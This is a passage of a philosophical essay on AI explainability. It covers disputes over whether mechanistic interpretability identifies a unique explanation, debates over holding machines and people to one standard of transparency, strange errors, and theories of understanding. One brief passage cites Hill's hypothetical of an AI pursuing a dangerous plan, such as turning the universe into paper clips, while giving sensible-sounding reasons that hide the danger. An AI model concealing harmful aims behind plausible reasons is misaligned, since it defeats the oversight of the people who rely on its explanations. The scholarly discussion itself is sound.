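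Geiger and colleagues discuss a reasoning task that psychologists have given to small children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. A pair of circles and a pair of squares are alike, and so are a circle with a square and a star with a cross. An obvious algorithm is to check each pair separately and then compare the results. Researchers trained a network on the task and looked for this algorithm inside it. They found no set of neurons that represented "the first pair matches", but they did find a representation of it after rotating the activations so that each new coordinate was a weighted mix of neurons.

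A rotation loses no information and is easy to undo, so it seems fair to rotate a network's activations before interpreting them. But once researchers allow some translation between activations and variables, they need to decide how much to allow.

### Too many correct explanations

The main objection to the model-centred programme is that incompatible explanations can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether the field's own criteria single out one mechanistic explanation, a property they call *identifiability*, borrowing the term from statistics. They used networks small enough for a computer to search thoroughly. One had two inner layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

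XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in many ways. For example, one can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or check whether the first is 1 without the second or the second without the first. Méloux and colleagues tested only two such algorithms and found 159 ways of locating them in the small network that earned a perfect score, including some for each algorithm. Starting instead from circuits, they found 85 parts of the network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each part allowed more than 500 consistent readings of its units as logical steps, giving over 45,000 explanations in total, most of them incompatible with each other.

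The problem was worse in larger networks. As the inner layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but using more than four tasks made no clear further difference.

There is evidence that the problem affects real models as well as toy networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that very different circuits can be faithful to the same behaviour, because the number of possible circuits grows much faster than the number of noticeably different results. Forty connections allow about a trillion subsets, and many of these must add up to nearly the same result. If the model's answer doesn't depend on tiny differences, those subsets will give the same answer.

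Yavuz found something similar by testing all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons in the riddle experiments. In 28 cases, the whole group switched the model's preference to the middle step. In 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so alone.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) reached a more drastic conclusion about causal abstraction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They proved that if the translation may be any reversible function, however complicated, any algorithm for a task perfectly describes any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that one could in principle list all the inputs, no layer loses information about the input, every answer is reachable from every layer, and the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit.

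Program P has no total for flat A, but a translator can supply one. To imitate raising A's total from 59 to 70, the translator adds 11 to P's final sum. The sum goes from −1 to 10, and P picks A, just as Q does. This works for every swap, so the explanation "it works out a total for each flat" now gets a perfect score on P. But the translator had to compute A's total to know that 11 was the right number, so the totals are in the translation, not in the program.

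Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. Using a small reversible network as the translator, they fitted the obvious algorithm for the task with two pairs to an untrained network with random weights, with a score of over 80%. They also tested language models on sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so that the next word should be "Juana". An algorithm for completing such sentences scored 100% on models with random weights. These results go beyond the proof, which assumes that the network can do the task.

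Researchers who allow only simple translations, such as rotations, may miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form. But if they allow any translation, even a perfect score is no evidence that an explanation is correct.

### Replies to the objection

Even if the objection is right, there is only one complete record of the calculation for any given input. So there is still a fact about what the network did, and the dispute is about which summary of the calculation is right.

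One reply is that some summaries that seem to compete describe the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied language models on a copying task, in which a sequence such as A B C D appears, A B C appears again later, and the model has to continue with D. They used rare words in some runs and common words in others, and extracted 75 circuits from five models. The circuits looked different, and those for rare words were larger. Yet connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small networks to follow two different rules depending on a cue. The tests found separate mechanisms in those networks.

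This deals with some of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted, since they treated the same algorithm in two locations as two explanations. It doesn't deal with the cases where two different algorithms both got a perfect score. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also provides evidence against it, since the paper varied seven choices that analysts have to make and obtained circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues may have got a different result because they varied the words while keeping the method largely the same. The *Explanation Multiplicity* result is more worrying for a regulator, because two competent analysts could report different mechanisms for the same model.

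Another reply is to run more demanding tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a tiny system in which two components, A and B, each copy the input, which is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either component is 1. Ordinary runs can't show that both components matter, because either one alone reproduces the system's behaviour. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size. But if the input is 0 and an experimenter forces B to 1, the system outputs 1, while the explanation that mentions only A predicts 0. Forcing A to 1 instead refutes the explanation that mentions only B. Only the explanation with both components predicts both results. In large networks, where a backup route may operate only in certain contexts, finding a set of interventions that rules out incomplete explanations is still an open problem.

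Geiger and colleagues, replying to Sutter and colleagues, accept the proof and agree that, in a minimal sense, the network implements all those algorithms. But they deny that each of the algorithms explains the network. People almost always want to know what the system will do next, on inputs that nobody has tried or after further training, rather than to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs. A contrived translation doesn't help them predict this.

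Experiments by Sutter and colleagues support this reply. When they fitted a translation on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, the score was low. They agree that generalisation should play a crucial role, although their translations did carry over to new examples in other experiments. Rotations also gave more sensible results than the powerful translators. In the largest model, their score followed the model's own progress on the task and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify their preference for simple translations. Still, Geiger and colleagues report work from 2025 in which researchers used such translations to predict how a model would behave on variants of a task where other prediction methods had trouble.

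This seems to be the best reply available, but if prediction decides between explanations, it matters what someone wants to predict. Geiger and colleagues agree that good explanations suit the goals and limitations of the people who use them. The model-centred standard can accommodate some of this dependence on people, because whether a prediction comes true doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the ur-explanation is unique. They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if those theories weren't at least roughly true. Likewise, an explanation that predicts a network's activations layer after layer and remains accurate under intervention is probably close to the real one. The argument is persuasive when a single explanation succeeds, but much less so when 159 succeed equally well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi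 could answer that their test, explanatory faithfulness, is stricter because it requires a match at every layer, whereas the usual score, as Méloux and colleagues point out, leaves out activations that the description doesn't mention. The stricter test would eliminate many of the 159, but perhaps more than one would remain.

Méloux and colleagues consider the view that having several explanations of a model is fine as long as each lets people predict and control it. Many engineers would be content with this view, but it judges explanations by how useful they are to people, and so abandons the model-centred standard.

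### What people still choose

People make choices at every stage of producing a model-centred explanation, although the standard is supposed to make explanations independent of their audience. They decide which property a probe should look for, and they label the examples. They also propose the algorithms to test by causal abstraction, and Méloux and colleagues know of no systematic way to do this. Even sparse autoencoders, which need no labels, require a researcher to assume that only a few features are active at a time and that each corresponds to a direction, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain. Pierucci and colleagues mention a finding that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which doesn't fit these assumptions neatly.

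As in any science, choosing the question is fairly harmless because it doesn't settle the answer. When an official asks whether a credit model uses applicants' postcodes, the network determines the answer.

A bigger problem arises when the choice of method changes the answer. Yavuz got opposite results for the same 12 neurons when zeroing them and when swapping their values. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared two ways of testing a circuit. The first kept only the connections that the search had selected. The second, which most studies use, kept every outgoing connection of the selected components. The circuit's accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the second test. An explanation may therefore look faithful under one test and unfaithful under the other, so anyone who reports a score should also report how they obtained it.

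Labels also limit what researchers can discover. Pierucci and colleagues note that methods that start from human categories are especially good at finding the features that models share with people. The many familiar concepts that researchers have found in language models, such as grammatical number and sentiment, are therefore weak evidence about how much else the models contain, including any concepts with no human equivalent.

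## The case for judging machines and people by one standard

A loan officer who turns down an applicant gives her reasons in words. Customers and courts usually accept that kind of answer, and nobody intervenes in her brain activity to check it. The double standard argument holds that it is wrong to ask for more when a machine makes the decision.

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) presents the best-known version of the argument. It was partly a response to a UK House of Lords committee, which said in 2018 that no AI system should substantially affect someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. The committee accepted that this might rule out neural networks for some uses for the time being. Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation, but they object to requiring that the explanation reveal a system's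 inner workings.

Hill (2024), in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning in three lines:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.

The argument depends on two claims, that machines and people are equally opaque (line 1) and that if they are, they should be treated equally (line 2). Critics have attacked both claims.

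### Beliefs, aims and brains

The argument that people are as opaque as machines rests largely on psychological evidence that people often don't know what caused their decisions and sincerely give other reasons afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues add examples from lending and the courts. A lender may be swayed by an applicant's grooming within seconds of meeting him. A judge may settle on the fair outcome first and then look for precedents that support it. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, which leaves that part of a judgment close to a black box even in law.

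People can deal with such decision-makers because they explain their behaviour at a suitable level. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three levels of explanation. One can explain what a thing does by its matter and the laws of physics (the *physical stance*), by its parts and what they are for (the *design stance*), or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and aims (the *intentional stance*). An intentional explanation might be that Mary stays in on Saturday because she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. A complete description of her neurons would not help anyone who wanted to know why she stayed in. Zerilli and colleagues argue that official reasons, including a judge's, are intentional explanations, and that nobody has ever required a human official to supply a design explanation.

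They want machines to provide something equivalent. One of their example explanations lists the factors that raised or lowered a car insurance customer's predicted risk, such as her age and her trips at night. Another tells her that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. The first is a feature attribution and the second is a counterfactual explanation, so the argument recommends much the same methods as the human-centred standard. However, supporters of that standard choose these methods because they help the customer, while Zerilli and colleagues also appeal to consistency with what people accept from each other.

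### Why people seem easier to understand

People worry more about algorithms than about human decision-makers, which is odd if humans are so opaque. Zerilli and colleagues suspect that people overestimate how transparent humans are. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) found evidence of this illusion in three experiments, each with about 400 online participants. Some participants read that a person decided whether a prisoner would reoffend, how good a job applicant was in a video interview, or whether a scan showed osteoarthritis. Others read that an algorithm made the decision.

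Participants rated how well they understood the decision process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), and explained it in detail. Half gave the rating first, and the other half wrote the explanation first. Trying to explain something tends to expose how little people know about it, so a large difference between the two groups' ratings suggests that the initial sense of understanding was an illusion.

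| Decision | Person, rated first | Algorithm, rated first | Person, explained first | Algorithm, explained first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Hiring | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosis | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Participants who gave ratings first felt they understood the person better by 1.4 to 1.8 points. Among those who had to explain first, the gap was only 0.2 points for the judge and 0.3 for the radiologist, but 0.8 for the recruiter.

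Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another person does it the same way. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to predict reoffending, and told others that it is very difficult. This time everyone gave ratings before and after explaining. When participants believed the task was easy, their ratings fell by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm. When they believed it was difficult, their ratings fell by 0.48 for the judge and 0.91 for the algorithm, a difference that was not statistically significant. Lowering people's confidence in their own ability reduced the illusion about the judge but had no clear effect on the illusion about the algorithm. In another experiment, asking people to list how they differed from a radiologist had a similar effect.

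This undermines one reason for asking more of machines, the feeling that human decisions are easier to follow. It doesn't show that people and machines are equally opaque, because the participants knew nothing about the particular judge or algorithm, and the experiments measured how well they thought they understood, not how well they could predict either one. Opacity also depends on the observer, and a clerk who has worked with a judge for ten years may know a great deal about how she decides.

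### What engineers can find out

Zerilli and colleagues accept that a stricter standard for machines might be right in areas where machines could do far better than people. They add that, to their knowledge, nobody had argued that algorithms have greater potential for transparency than people. The philosophers Günther and Kasirzadeh have since argued this, and they give two arguments for holding algorithms to a stricter standard.

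Explaining a machine from the intentional stance, in terms of beliefs and decisions, can leave out the fault that made it fail. On Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, the software that adjusted the plane's angle depended heavily on a single sensor. The sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down, and 189 people died. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it. That explanation omits the most important fact, which is that the design allowed one bad sensor to cause a crash. Günther and Kasirzadeh suspect that the same is true of any machine that goes wrong because of a technical detail.

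Günther and Kasirzadeh notice that design explanations may matter for people too, in which case the standard could still be the same for both. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, for example, a good explanation cites the disorder and not a wish to offend. They answer that engineers can often explain an algorithm's design, while nobody can yet trace most human decisions to the wiring of the brain. Engineers can also change the algorithm, which makes them more responsible for what it does. If decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably practical, machines should by default meet a higher standard. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that other considerations can override this default, for example when meeting it would mean giving up a powerful but opaque system.

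This seems right, and the methods developed for the model-centred standard strengthen it. Engineers can run activation patching experiments on a network but not on a parole board, although the resulting explanations are disputed.

Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument concerns networks that work perfectly well but have no reasons that anyone can state. They imagine an image classifier with 1,200 inputs, one for each pixel, that decides whether a picture contains a dog. One of the quantities that settles its answer might be

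x₁⁷ · (1 / x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

where each x is the colour value of a pixel. No everyday belief corresponds to this quantity. One could still say truthfully that the answer would have been different if the second pixel had been blue. But that fact about one picture may be no guide to the next, and Dennett allows an intentional explanation only where it reliably predicts behaviour. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that only design explanations are available for such systems, which they call proper black boxes.

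The argument is weaker than the one about faults. People can't state the visual features they use to recognise a dog either, and no one concludes that their judgements need a design explanation. If the classifier is accurate, "it detected a dog" also predicts its answers fairly well. And a design explanation made up of such formulas may be available but impossible for anyone to understand.

In a later paper, *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli proposes a test for intentional explanations of machines. They should let people predict a system's outputs much better than chance, and at least as accurately as the reasons people give predict human decisions. He sees no basis for thinking that machines would do worse on this test. But he says only that such explanations will *often* be enough to judge whether a decision is justified, and he discusses when deeper ones are required.

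### Reasons as commitments

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, thinks this comparison overlooks how giving a reason affects what people do afterwards. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, and the next day hires someone with even less. Her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency rather than simply update their theory of what influences her. People know this, so once they have given a reason they tend to act on it, even if it didn't originally motivate them. Peters cites experiments in which people who had been tricked into defending a choice they never made often stuck to it later.

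The explanation systems that Peters discusses, such as LIME, explain a black box without influencing what it does next. Suppose a system predicts reoffending partly from ethnicity, and ethnicity correlates with age in the records. The explainer might report that age was decisive. Some predictions based on that report would come true because of the correlation, but the report would stay wrong until a programmer noticed. A judge who gave the same false reason, by contrast, would feel some pressure to start deciding by age.

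Peters also argues that an expert's unexplained intuitions may have sound origins. A doctor may have learned a rule with its justification, applied it for years and forgotten the justification. Peters admits that people absorb prejudices in the same way, and that they don't always act in line with the reasons they give. He claims only that human decisions are *sometimes* more transparent than machine decisions. That is enough to refute the view that the two are equally opaque, if the view means that human decisions are never more transparent. At the time of writing, he knew of no study comparing how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions.

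A commitment about future decisions does little to help someone who has already received one. If the recruiter rejected the applicant because of his accent but told him the reason was his experience, later applicants will benefit if she now applies that reason consistently, but he still has a false explanation. Peters's point may matter more as a warning. People trust reasons partly because the person giving them will usually stand by them, and a machine that produces the same sentences may gain that trust without having earned it.

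In *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), Peters suggests that requiring full transparency before trusting AI in science might be too demanding. He points out that empirical science done entirely by humans also involves a risk of error.

### Equally opaque, but not equally safe

Hill accepts for the sake of argument that people and AI systems are equally opaque, but denies that this means they should be treated equally. In his view, people tolerate the hidden parts of human decision-making because they are much the same in everyone, have changed slowly, and don't lead to wildly dangerous choices. The hidden processes of AI systems vary with their data, design and goals, and change quickly. His most extreme example is an AI that follows its instructions in some strange way and turns the universe into paper clips. A machine could pursue such a plan while giving reasons as sensible as any person's,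 which would make the danger harder to notice.

Hill makes the same point about discrimination. Zerilli and colleagues argue that bias doesn't justify holding machines to a stricter standard, because people are biased too. Hill calls this a powerful reply to the worry that machines will copy human racism, but it doesn't answer the worry that they will invent new forms of it that nobody knows to look for.

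Hill denies that he is defending a double standard. If new kinds of humans appeared who were as varied and fast-changing as AI systems, and perhaps as indifferent to everyone else, he would not trust them with decisions based on their stated reasons either. He applies the same rule to everyone: the less stable, uniform and safe decision-makers' hidden processes are, the more transparent they need to be.

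Zerilli and colleagues come close to this view, since they hold that the standard of transparency should depend on the stakes. They use this principle to answer the objection that one algorithm can affect millions of people, pointing out that a supreme court can too. Another objection is that nobody can punish an algorithm. They reply that punishment exists to correct bad motives, which algorithms don't have. Neither reply addresses Hill's claim that the hidden processes in machines are themselves more dangerous than those in people. Hill offers little evidence for that claim, and his description of human opacity as safe is too generous, given the harm human leaders have chosen to do. But his argument only requires people to be safer or more predictable than the machines in question.

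### Strange errors

One could answer Hill by pointing to results. Patients trust a doctor with a good record without inspecting her brain, so perhaps a machine with a better record deserves at least as much trust. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, ask whether that follows. In their example, an oncologist has been right in 950 of 1,000 cases and a medical AI in 990. The oncologist considers a patient eligible for chemotherapy and the AI does not. If only the number of past errors matters, the AI's judgement is better justified.

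They use an example from Humphreys to show that something else matters. A man called Roger almost always identifies pictures of cubes correctly, but once in a while he says a cube is a hippopotamus. Humphreys suggests that such a mistake should make us less confident that even Roger's correct answers rest on knowledge of cubes.

Image classifiers make mistakes like Roger's. In a well-known adversarial example, a network classified a slightly altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99% confidence. Rathkopf and Heinrichs define a *strange error* as one that results from differences in the input that people can't notice or would think irrelevant, and that would strike people who knew the right answer as radically wrong. Some ordinary, unaltered photographs also cause such errors.

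A count of errors is informative about a person because people already know roughly what human errors are like. Doctors confuse similar diseases, and their colleagues know which cases to check twice. A count of a machine's errors doesn't show what those errors are like. In the example, the oncologist makes 50 errors per thousand cases and the AI makes 10. If the AI's average error did more than five times as much harm as the oncologist's, perhaps because no one thought to check for it, the AI would do more harm in total.

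This doesn't quite prove that the AI is less likely to be right about the patient. Someone who had to bet on a single case, knowing only the two track records, should still bet on the AI. Strange errors matter more for deciding how much supervision a system needs and how far to trust its track record in new conditions. They also matter less when only two answers are possible, as Rathkopf and Heinrichs admit, because it is unclear how either answer could be radically wrong.

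They consider a rule that would allow only systems whose answers never stray from the truth by more than some distance δ, measured by human judgements of similarity. But testing could never show that a system satisfies the rule for every input, and the rule might exclude accurate systems in favour of less accurate ones. They want a general theory of when strange errors occur, and expect that people will have to live with such errors until one exists. So the argument supports learning more about how machines fail, but not necessarily refusing to use opaque machines.

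### Keeping the existing duty to give reasons

In most legal systems, public authorities have to give reasons for their decisions. In Verfassungsblog's *Thoughts on the Black Box* (2022), Slosser, Olsen and Hildebrandt propose keeping this duty the same whether a person or a machine made the decision. An official who refuses someone a benefit must state the legal basis, so that the applicant can appeal or apply again. The official doesn't have to describe how her brain arrived at the decision or how she overcame her biases. The proposal applies the same standard to machines: "The human standard of reason giving, no more, no less." The authority would remain responsible for the decision and have to answer questions about it in ordinary language.

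They also suggest a test to check that a machine meets the standard, modelled on Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. A caseworker and an algorithm each draft a decision on the same case. A senior official, who doesn't know which draft is which, picks the more convincing one, then finalises and signs it. The final decision becomes part of the data the algorithm learns from.

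An advantage of the proposal is that a lawyer can assess a legal justification without knowing what caused the decision. If the law grants a benefit to anyone below a certain income, the official can look up the applicant's income. But where officials have discretion, a system could select against an ethnic group and still draft a lawful reason for every refusal. The senior official choosing the most plausible draft would see nothing wrong with any of them. A prejudiced caseworker could do the same, so supporters of a single standard don't regard this as a problem specific to machines. The EU Court of Justice requires more than a legal justification for at least some automated decisions, since it held that CK was entitled to an account of the procedure actually applied to her data.

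Slosser and colleagues restrict the proposal to routine decisions with many similar precedents, such as consumer complaints and applications for certain benefits. They also concede that it assumes the reasons officials give now are good enough. If those reasons are vague, extending the same duty to machines could make the vagueness permanent.

### Which parts are about facts

The idea that machines and people are equally opaque is a factual claim only once someone specifies the level of explanation and who is supposed to understand it. It is false if it concerns what specialists can inspect and manipulate, because they can do far more with a network's activations than with a brain. If it concerns stated reasons, its truth depends on how well those reasons match and predict what people and machines do, which experiments can measure. Experiments can also show how often machines make strange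 errors and whether their hidden processes are as unstable as Hill believes.

Even if people and machines are equally opaque, whether to treat them equally also depends on values. Experiments can't show whether a rejected applicant should be told what caused the decision or only given a justification she can contest, or how much accuracy is worth giving up for transparency. Nor can they show whether what people currently accept from each other is good enough.

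Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, gives a reason to think that demanding explanations from algorithms may not always be a double standard. People plan their lives around decisions about jobs, college places and insurance, and they can't plan well if they don't know what affects those decisions. Even an accurate and fair algorithm could leave them without this knowledge. They need to know which changes would alter the outcome, but not how the algorithm encodes this. Vaassen points out that they have the same need when people make the decision. A committee that turns someone down because of her weak references should therefore tell her so, whether or not it used a machine.

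## Does an explanation need someone who understands it?

A complete record of a network's calculation includes every step that leads to the output, but it is too long for anyone to read in full. Whether it explains the output depends on what an explanation is, and philosophers disagree about that. If an explanation has to produce understanding in a person, what the model-centred standard requires may not be an explanation. If an explanation doesn't have to produce understanding, or if something other than a person could understand it, supporters of the human-centred standard need a further reason for giving priority to human understanding.

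### Explanations as facts and as messages

Suppose a house burns down because of faulty wiring, and no investigator ever finds out. On what philosophers call the ontic conception of explanation, the wiring still explains the fire, because an explanation is the set of causes that produced the event. (Ayonrinde and Jaburi's "ontic" condition is weaker, requiring only that the things an explanation mentions exist.) On the rival communicative conception, explaining is an act in which someone gives an audience information about causes so that the audience will understand. In that sense, nobody has explained the fire.

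Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, adopts the communicative conception for AI systems but doesn't think it has to conflict with the ontic conception, since a message can include the causes that the ontic conception counts as the explanation. If so, part of the dispute between the two standards is about how to use the word "explanation". Both sides can agree that an output has causes whether or not anyone knows them, and that a buyer needs to know some of them.

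Páez objects in *Axe the X in XAI* that the ontic conception makes it trivial to call a neural network explainable, because everything with causes would have an explanation, whether or not anyone knows it. This is a fair objection to using the ontic conception to reassure people about opaque systems. But the conception is still useful, because a message about what the network did can be wrong only if there is a fact about what it did.

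Neither conception mentions human beings. An explanation needs an audience only under the communicative conception, and that audience might be a program that uses a fault report to make a repair, provided that a program can understand anything.

### Grasping a true explanation

Many philosophers hold that understanding why something happened means grasping a correct explanation of it. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart condenses several such accounts into a few conditions. The person must have an explanation, meaning an argument that leads to the event and contains something like a law or a cause. The explanation must be correct, at least in its central respects. The person must also accept it, have good reason to, and be able to work with it. The conditions don't include a feeling of understanding, because people have had that feeling about explanations that explained very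 little.

To understand something, and not just know it, a person must be able to work with an explanation of it. Páez borrows an example from the philosopher Henk de Regt, in which a student knows and can say that carbon dioxide causes global warming but has no idea of the greenhouse effect. She knows the cause but doesn't understand the warming. The philosopher Alison Hills, whose account Beisbart discusses, lists the abilities such a student lacks: following an explanation, putting it in her own words, inferring the effect from the cause, and doing the same when the cause or the effect is slightly different.

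Nothing in Hills's list requires a human being. A language model can restate an explanation and work out what would follow from slightly different facts. Acceptance is the harder condition for a machine, because philosophers disagree about whether machines believe or accept anything. Beisbart sets this question aside and treats networks as tools that people use. But the account limits understanding to agents that can accept an explanation, so it leaves open whether machines can understand one.

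### Can an explanation of an opaque model be true?

Human beings also have trouble meeting the condition that an explanation be correct. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez argues that nobody can give a strictly true explanation of an opaque model's decisions. Philosophers of science have usually insisted that explanations be true, because otherwise discarded theories would still explain things. To know that an explanation is true, people need access to whatever produced the event, and Páez thinks they lack this access when a model is opaque.

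The philosophers Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher disagree, and *Axe the X in XAI* is largely a reply to them. They hold that complexity never makes a thing unexplainable. On Carl Hempel's classic account, explaining an event means deducing it from laws and particular facts. Replacing one law with a thousand that together imply it makes the deduction longer, but it is still a deduction. They argue that a network's weights and input together explain its output in the same way.

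Páez answers that even someone who could see every weight would not know how the weights relate to the features of the input. In the program that scores flats, raising the light rating by 0.1 always adds 3 points, but in a neural network the effect of changing one input depends on the values of the others. Páez also argues that nobody can verify which weights produced an output, because many different settings of the weights predict equally well. A true description of the model exists, but it is "forever inaccessible to human subjects".

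The point about verification seems mistaken. Other weights might have given the same predictions, but anyone who has the model can read the weights it uses. Páez's earlier paper also appeals to the randomness that developers introduce when they train and test a network, but the later paper accepts that a trained network does not behave randomly.

The point about interpreting the weights is stronger, but it doesn't show that every shorter description is false. "It works out a total for each flat and takes the higher one" leaves out nearly everything about program Q's code and is still true of Q. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether a large network has a true description of that kind. Méloux and colleagues found that incompatible descriptions of even tiny networks can pass the same tests, so Páez may be right about many models in practice. But failing to find a true description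 wouldn't prove that finding one is impossible.

### Useful falsehoods and the charge of rationalisation

Páez concludes that people should stop demanding strictly true explanations and aim for understanding, which is possible without them. The philosopher Catherine Elgin uses the term "felicitous falsehoods" for simplifications that are literally false but help people understand. Páez gives the example of a subway map, which gets the lines, stations and intersections right but the distances and the positions of the tunnels wrong. In Elgin's phrase, the map is "true enough" for a passenger, though it would not be for someone digging a new tunnel.

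Critics of methods such as LIME think that the falsehoods in them do harm. The network doesn't compute the weighted sum that LIME fits to its behaviour. Babic and colleagues, whom Fleisher quotes, say that people come away with "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the network works. Fleisher calls this the rationalisation objection and states it as an argument:

1. The simple model computes a different function from the network.
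2. The simple model sometimes gives different answers from the network.
3. An explanation with both of these features probably doesn't give people much understanding.
4. So explanations of this kind don't give people much understanding.

Fleisher accepts lines 1 and 2. If the simple model always gave the same answers, nobody would need the network. But line 3 is false, Fleisher argues, because successful scientific models have both features. The ideal gas law is

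PV = nRT

where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. The law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and didn't attract each other. Real molecules do take up space and attract each other, and the van der Waals equation corrects for both:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here a reflects the attraction between the molecules, and b reflects their size. This equation is more accurate over a wider range, but someone who learns only the simpler law still partly understands why heating a sealed container raises the pressure.

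Some models are much further from the truth. Vampire bats feed hungry companions with blood from their own meals, and biologists have used game theory to explain how such sharing could evolve. They assume in their model that bats interact only in pairs, reproduce asexually and belong to an infinite population. These assumptions are false, but they remove complications that would hide the long-run benefit of returning favours.

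Fleisher argues that LIME's falsehoods help in the same ways. They make the explanation simple enough to use. They mark some influences as unimportant by setting them to zero, just as setting a and b to zero turns the van der Waals equation into the ideal gas law. They also leave out real influences that would distract from the pattern a person is asking about.

For example, the flat-scoring system gives a 6-point bonus to large, light flats. If LIME tries only small changes to flat A, none of them triggers the bonus, and LIME returns the plain weights. These weights don't accurately describe the whole system, but they are a good explanation of A's score of 59.

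Now suppose the buyer plans to knock through a wall, which would raise A's light rating from 0.3 to 0.8, enough for the bonus. She would expect a score of 40 + 24 + 10 = 74 from the weights, but the system would give 80. The ideal gas law also fails outside certain conditions, but scientists know fairly well what those conditions are, whereas a user of LIME often doesn't know where the explanation stops working. Páez requires that the limitations of simplified models be fully disclosed.

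Fleisher considers a related worry that if nobody fully understands the network, nobody can tell a good simplification from a story that merely sounds plausible. Scientists face the same problem with the climate and subatomic particles, Fleisher replies, and they judge their models by how well they predict and how well they fit the other evidence. Fleisher admits that current methods may often fail by these measures, since LIME and SHAP can disagree about which features mattered most in the same decision.

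This seems a good reply to the claim that simplified explanations can never give understanding, but we still have to show that each method does. Fleisher also doesn't excuse every falsehood. A lender's explanation can harmlessly leave out a bonus that couldn't have affected the applicant, but it can't name the wrong cause. If the lender tells her that her income was too low, that is a proper reason only if her income drove the decision.

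Which falsehoods are useful depends on who uses them. People prefer the ideal gas law partly because the van der Waals equation is more work, but the extra work is negligible for a computer. A machine that could understand might need fewer simplifications than people do, or different ones.

### Understanding as an ability

If understanding can include some falsehood, something other than complete truth has to distinguish it from a mere feeling of understanding. De Regt proposes that skill does this. According to Beisbart, De Regt holds that people understand a phenomenon if they have an explanation that is consistent, fits the evidence and draws on an intelligible theory. A theory is intelligible to people who can work out its consequences without exact calculation. Standards of intelligibility change over time. In the seventeenth century people thought that mechanics made sense only if bodies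 acted on each other by direct contact, but after Newton's success they came to regard gravity acting at a distance as a model of intelligibility.

Páez applies this approach to AI. People understand a system if they can use what they know about it, for example to work out what it would have done in other circumstances, or to repair, improve or game it. Others can then test whether they understand. The philosopher Petri Ylikoski, whom Páez quotes, holds that the ability may have any basis "as long as the performance is correct".

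Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, sort the relevant abilities into six groups, using a system that ranks job applicants as their example:

- *Recognising*: a manager sees that the 10 next to a name is the applicant's rank.
- *Assessing*: a rejected applicant judges whether her rank was unfair.
- *Predicting*: a careers consultant can tell roughly how the system will rank a client.
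- *Intervening*: an applicant rewrites her application to get a better rank, or a developer changes the system.
- *Explaining*: someone describes what caused a ranking, or how the parts of the system produce it.
- *Designing*: a developer specifies the parts of such a system and how they fit together. Training a neural network doesn't count, because the developer never specifies how it works.

The later abilities tend to be harder, but they don't always include the earlier ones. Someone may be able to explain how the system reached a ranking without knowing enough about the job to judge whether the ranking was sensible. Speith and colleagues therefore think it is too vague to ask for "sufficient understanding" of a system without saying who has to be able to do what.

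There is some experimental evidence that an explanation can improve one of these abilities without improving another. In a study by van der Waa and colleagues, which Páez describes, rule-based explanations made people better at identifying the factor behind a system's advice, but not at predicting its advice in new situations. Counterfactual explanations helped with neither.

Speith and colleagues write about human abilities because they want AI systems to be understandable to people. But they also draw on Thórisson and colleagues, who propose testing whether a potentially intelligent agent can predict a phenomenon, achieve goals with it, explain it and re-create it. A machine could take this test before anyone has settled whether it has beliefs.

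Some versions of the ability account may too easily count machines as understanding. An exact copy of a network predicts everything the network will do, but hardly anyone would say the copy understands the network, so prediction alone is not enough for understanding. De Regt's condition that people manage without exact calculation would exclude the copy, and so would a requirement to explain.

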